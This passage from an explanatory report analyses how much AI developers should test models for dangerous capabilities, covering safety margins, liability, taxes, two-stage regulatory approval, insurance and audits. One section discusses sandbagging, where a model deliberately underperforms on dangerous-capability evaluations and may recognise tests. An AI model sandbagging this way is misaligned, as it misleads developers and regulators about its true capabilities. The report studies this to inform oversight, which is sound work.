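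Calculating the margin explicitly also gives developers a reason to test better. If further elicitation left the median at 5 but reduced the spread from 1 to 0.5, the best margin at a loss ratio of 100 would fall from 51 to 16. More models would then qualify for release, and a borderline model would be no riskier than before. With a fixed margin, a developer gains nothing from narrowing the uncertainty, and careful elicitation only makes its model look more dangerous.

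Developers can also be too cautious by multiplying separate margins together. Suppose later advances independently add headroom with a median of 2 and a spread of 0.5. At a loss ratio of 100, the margin for these advances would be about 6.4. Multiplying this by the margin of 51 for the other source of headroom gives about 330, but the correct combined margin is about 135, because extreme headroom from both sources at once is unlikely.

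Explicit calculation requires someone to supply the distribution, and a precise answer can hide how little evidence supports it. For a developer with few records, using a rough margin may be more honest.

### Recalculating the margin from recorded misses

A developer could publish one simple margin and recalculate it every year. Another team would retest each model, as METR suggests, and record how far its performance exceeded the original measurement. If ten retests gave a median headroom of 8 instead of 5, with the same spread of 1, the margin at a loss ratio of 10 would rise from 19 to 30. The EU Code has a related requirement that signatories' margins take account of how accurate similar assessments were in the past.

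Counting only the misses would be too slow a way to check the margin. A margin suited to a loss ratio of 100 should fail for about one model in 101. If the developer had mistakenly chosen a margin that fails for one model in 11, it would still have a 39% chance of seeing no misses in ten retests. It is better to estimate the median and spread from the size of every gain, including those well within the margin.

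The margin should also be larger when the record is short. If the median of 5 and spread of 1 came from only ten models, allowing for the uncertainty in both figures would raise the margin from 19 to about 23 at a loss ratio of 10, and from 51 to about 97 at a loss ratio of 100.

Recalculating the margin gives developers back some of the discretion that a fixed margin removes. METR worries that developers who update their evaluations after crossing a threshold will face intense pressure to build new ones that give the answer they want. A developer could reduce this risk by fixing the formula and the dates in advance and leaving the retests to independent experts. It would also need a penalty for missing data, such as an automatic increase in the margin when nobody has retested the models. Otherwise a company could avoid recording misses by not retesting.

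### When no margin is large enough

A safety margin helps only if the test result is some guide to what the model can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines when this is true.

If the danger comes from people, the developer can compare the testers with the likely attackers, as Barnett and Thiergart proposed. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outmatch the lone terrorists who might misuse a model. But no team can match all the researchers who might improve a published model over the following years. A developer that keeps the model on secure servers can repeat the test as methods advance, so its safety margin only has to cover improvements made before the next test.

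If the danger comes from the model itself, the developer has to show either that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging or that training has removed the behaviour. Redwood Research argues that if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its poor results may look suspicious beside its other scores, but if it sandbags on many, engineers have more chances to train the behaviour away.

This is less reassuring when the evaluator has only a few dangerous tasks. If there are ten, split evenly between training and testing, and the model underperforms on only one of the test tasks, training might never correct that underperformance. Human demonstrations may also fail to bring out abilities that depend on strategies no person would use. When Redwood published this analysis, it did not think the models of the time were capable of such targeted sandbagging, but that is less reassuring now that models recognise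 tests more often.

Redwood Research accepts that a safety margin can cover imprecise elicitation, where training recovers most but not all of an ability. But if elicitation fails completely, the measured score sets no limit on the true capability. In the illustration with a spread of 1 and a loss ratio of 100, a 0.5% chance of such a failure raises the best margin from 51 to about 66. If the chance is above about 1%, no margin is large enough, and the developer should use the fallback until it has better evidence that the model is not sandbagging.

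## The developer's loss and society's loss

The example evaluation has so far used a single set of losses, as if whoever decides when to stop testing would also suffer all the harm from a mistake. In practice the developer usually decides, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

Suppose the developer bears 5% (an invented figure) of the loss from a missed capability, but the full cost of testing and of a needless fallback. A miss then costs the developer 50 instead of 1,000. Releasing the model at once has an expected loss of 0.02 × 50, or 1, far below the fallback's 9.8. One testing campaign has a 0.016 chance of finding the capability and saving the developer 50, so it is worth 0.8 but costs 1. The developer therefore releases the model without testing.

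| Plan | Developer's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Fallback at once | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| One campaign | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Two campaigns | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Three campaigns | 3.0 | 3.1 |

Society's loss includes the developer's. Two campaigns are still the best plan for society, but the developer's choice leaves society with an expected loss of 20, about twice the loss from using the fallback without any testing.

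The developer wouldn't have to bear the whole loss to choose the right plan. It would run one campaign if it bore more than about 6% of the loss, and two if it bore more than about 31%. If it bore less than about 1%, it would release even a model it knew to be dangerous, because its share of the harm would be smaller than the 10 it would lose by holding the model back. Testing would then be useless unless somebody else could act on the result.

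### Where the gap comes from

The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may have no contract with the developer and no say in how much it tests. They could sue, but they would have to prove that a particular model contributed to the harm. If victims could prove this in only one case out of 20, a developer that was fully liable in law would still expect to pay for only 5% of the harm.

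A company also cannot pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper. A company that could not pay full damages has too little reason to be careful, and little reason to insure itself against claims it would never have to pay. If the developer's assets are worth 50, making it liable for the full 1,000 changes nothing. The gap widens as the possible loss grows. If the possible loss were 10,000, four campaigns would be best for society, but the developer could still lose only 50 and would still run none.

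Competition makes testing cost the developer more than it costs society. If a customer switches to a rival during a week of testing, the developer loses the sale, but society loses very little because the customer still gets a model. Suppose a developer would bear the whole loss from a miss, but each campaign costs it 5 in testing and lost sales, while the cost to society is still 1. The developer would run one campaign instead of two.

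Rivals can also benefit from what a campaign discovers, such as a better elicitation method. The third campaign in the example costs about 0.3 more than it is worth. If it produced methods worth 0.5 to rivals, society would gain from it, but the developer would still have no reason to pay for it.

### A model with uncertain harm and honest disagreement

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add another source of the gap, which is that developers may sincerely believe their systems are safer than the regulator does. In their preprint, one developer can sell an AI system in two periods, the short run and the long run. Each user gets a benefit, u, but each sale also does an uncertain amount of harm to everybody else, for example by making fraud easier. If N is the population and h is the expected harm to each person from one more user, society gains from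 full release only if

u ≥ (N + 1) × h

The extra 1 stands for the developer, which suffers the harm as one more person would. Left alone, the developer counts only its own share of the harm and releases the system to everyone if u ≥ h. This leaves out harm to the users. In a version where the developer suffers no harm, it always releases the system immediately.

The developer can also sell to a limited group first. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the system is, and everyone sees the result. Guerreiro and colleagues compare this with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Unlike an elicitation campaign in a laboratory, a limited release puts the system into real use, where it can harm outsiders during the test.

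The model also includes no fixed cost of testing, so its developer either releases the system untested or tests it on too many people. Only the first mistake resembles the one in the example evaluation.

### Why taxing the harm is not enough

Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. In this model, charging for the actual harm solves the problem if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, because the developer then faces society's losses. But an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. In the example evaluation, a developer that would have to pay the full 1,000 but put the prior at 0.001 instead of 0.02 would expect to lose 1 by releasing at once. A campaign would be worth only 0.8 to it, the same as if it accepted the 0.02 prior but bore 5% of the loss.

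The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance, using its own estimate of the expected harm. This can correct the decision to release, but the developer's optimism still distorts the test. A developer who expects good results values the test more than the regulator does. Suppose the chance of learning something grows with the square root of the number of users, and the developer thinks a good result is twice as likely as the regulator does. Under the model's formula, the developer would test on four times as many users as it should.

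A tax could correct this only if it were higher for more optimistic developers. But the regulator cannot observe what developers believe, and each would pretend to be pessimistic in order to pay less. If the regulator sets one rate for all developers, it can get the amount of testing right only on average.

Limited liability causes a further problem. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer never pays more than its revenue from the same period. Suppose it earns 10 from a model with a 0.02 chance of causing a loss of 1,000. If it is charged only after harm occurs, it pays at most 10, so it expects to pay 0.2 and releases the model. If it is charged in advance for the expected harm of 20, it loses all its revenue and gains nothing from release. Advance charges therefore lead to the right decision about final release. But they fail during the test because the developer can lose only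 its revenue from the test group, so it again tests on too many people.

For elicitation campaigns, limited liability is probably the more serious of the two problems, since most campaigns don't expose the public to the model.

### The two-stage rule

The solution that Guerreiro and colleagues propose controls quantities instead of prices:

1. The regulator allows full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Otherwise, it requires a test and limits the number of users.
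2. After the test, the regulator uses the result to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model would like to test on more people than the limit allows, so they all test on exactly as many as it allows. The rule also works under limited liability, since it doesn't rely on the developer's ability to pay. A tax could achieve the same result only if it took all the revenue of any developer that departed from the approved numbers, and such a tax would in effect be a limit.

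If a release cannot be reversed, the rule reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid it. Laboratory testing could still provide information before a developer publishes a model's weights, but the analysis behind the rule does not cover this kind of testing.

The model measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so the rule is optimal according to those beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the rule enforces the regulator's mistake. The model also assumes that developers are never more pessimistic than society, and that both sides see the same test result. An AI model that recognised the test and underperformed would mislead both.

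Both stages matter in the example evaluation. Suppose the regulator's only role is to approve the release if it is better than the fallback on the evidence so far. One null result would be enough for approval, so the developer would run one campaign to avoid the fallback, then stop. Society's expected loss would be 5.0, compared with 2.8 if the regulator also required a second campaign.

### How the conclusion changed

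The first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), instead found that regulatory approval was not enough, and that mandatory testing combined with limited liability came close to the best outcome. One advantage of that combination was that developers would not need permission to release a system.

In the 2023 model, the developer also chose how novel to make its system, and the harm from more novel systems was more uncertain. Approval did nothing to stop the developer from choosing too much novelty. The model assumed that everyone agreed about the risk and that a test on a tiny group revealed the harm completely. Once the harm was known, even limited liability made the developer withdraw a harmful system, because paying for the harm would take all its revenue.

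By the March 2025 version, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) had added disagreement about the risk and made the two-stage rule their main result. The 2026 model still doesn't let developers choose how novel to make their systems, so it doesn't show that the earlier objection to approval was wrong: a developer that expects approval might build something too risky. The earlier conclusion still appears in Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI*, a summary for general readers, for instance.

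The example evaluation gives the 2023 combination some support. If a law required two campaigns, a developer bearing 5% of the loss would use the fallback after a discovery, since it would lose 50 by releasing the model. Mandatory testing without approval would be enough for that developer, but not for one bearing less than 1% of the loss.

### What pushes developers to test more

Developers do test their models, and in 2026 OpenAI held back a model over behaviour it had observed, so the developer in the example is less careful than real ones. A visible disaster would damage a company's reputation. In the example, if a miss cost the developer 13 in lost business on top of the 50, one campaign would become worthwhile. But a second would be worthwhile only if the developer's total loss from a miss were about 308. Reputational losses, like liability, also cannot exceed everything the company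 has.

Customers can demand safety if the harm falls on them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier of a language model and several competing firms that use it. The firms, not the supplier, pay for accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. The supplier still benefits from making the model safer, because the firms will pay higher fees for a safer one.

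However, the supplier captures only part of the gain. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription, the supplier captures half of the gain, and the benefit of its safety data grows with the square root of the amount. If the firms also invest in safety, Tsoy's formula implies that the supplier invests only a quarter of what would maximise the industry's profit. Competition makes the firms invest more than would maximise their joint profit, although it can also leave them with less money to invest. The model assumes that the firms are alike and leaves out catastrophic risks, so it mostly shows how customers might discourage ordinary errors.

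Customers can also overlook harm to themselves. In an extension of their model, Guerreiro and colleagues find that such customers keep paying full price and that the gap between the developer's choice and society's widens.

Staff may refuse to work for a company they consider reckless, and managers may test more because they fear an accident would bring stricter laws. Insurers could charge careful developers less, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have instead tried to exclude AI from corporate policies.

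Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the incentives to get worse. They assume that the cost of automating work falls rapidly with computing power, while the cost of checking the results falls much less because people have limited time. Companies then gain by deploying systems that nobody has properly checked, and society bears the risk. They also warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence if both share blind spots.

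If that problem were solved, cheaper checking would help a lot. The developer in the example would run one campaign if the cost fell from 1 to 0.5, even though it bore only 5% of the loss.

None of this work gives a figure to replace the invented 5%. Guerreiro et al. and Tsoy derive their results from assumptions rather than estimating the gap from data, and Catalini et al. present their account as an economic theory.

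### Which part of the calculation each remedy changes

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer's share of the loss from a miss | Limited assets, optimism and the difficulty of proving the cause |
| Compulsory insurance | The price of releasing a poorly tested model | The insurer must be able to judge the risk |
| Mandatory testing | The number of campaigns | The developer may run weak campaigns |
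| Approval | Who makes the release decision | The regulator may weigh the losses badly |
| Independent auditors | The detection probability, and trust in the result | They may lack access or the power to stop a release |

Compulsory insurance could, in principle, make the developer's costs match society's. An insurer that used the example's figures and covered the full loss would charge 20 for an untested model, about 4.1 after one null result and 0.8 after two. The developer would then choose two campaigns even if it owned very little. But an insurer that couldn't tell a careful campaign from a careless one would charge the same for both. Any insurer would also need enough capital to pay for a catastrophe, or it would be judgment-proof too.

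Mandatory testing has a similar problem. A developer that wants permission to release its model has no reason to want a campaign to find anything. If two campaigns were required and the developer ran weak ones, each with a detection probability of 0.3, society's expected loss would be 11.8, which is higher than the loss from using the fallback without any testing.

Independent auditors could prevent this by checking the methods or running campaigns themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Both promises are voluntary, and Anthropic had previously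 dropped its commitment to pause.

A government can legally require outside review, which is the idea behind Illinois's audit law. How much such a law helps depends on what the auditors must examine. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own policy would have to pass a company whose policy required no campaigns. Auditors would be more useful if they estimated the detection probability, for example by trying the company's methods on models with planted abilities. Even then, an audit doesn't change the developer's losses, so somebody must be able to act on a bad result.

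Guerreiro and colleagues think the best remedy depends on which problem is largest. Liability works well if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and can pay for the harm. The case for testing and approval is stronger if developers and regulators disagree or if developers can't pay. They see the United States as closer to liability and the European Union as closer to testing and approval.

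### When the regulator asks for too much

A regulator has incentives of its own. The public will blame it for approving a model that causes a disaster, but people who would have benefited from a delayed model may never know what they missed. Economists have long made this criticism of drug regulators.

Suppose a regulator counts the full loss from a missed capability, but only 5% of the cost of testing and of the loss from needless caution. It would demand four campaigns instead of two, raising society's expected loss from 2.8 to 4.0. If each campaign had a detection probability of only 0.3, the regulator would impose the fallback at once, although society would do better with six campaigns. If it gave no weight to lost benefits, it would always impose the fallback, and society's expected loss would be 9.8.

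With these illustrative figures, all of those mistakes do less damage than the developer's decision to release the model untested. This ranking could change if the model had a real chance of preventing a separate catastrophe.

Strict rules can also affect who stays in the market. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, but that standards set too high can make firms stop using the model or drive the supplier out of the market. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant companies may shape regulation to suit themselves. A large developer might welcome a requirement for four campaigns if its smaller rivals could afford only two.
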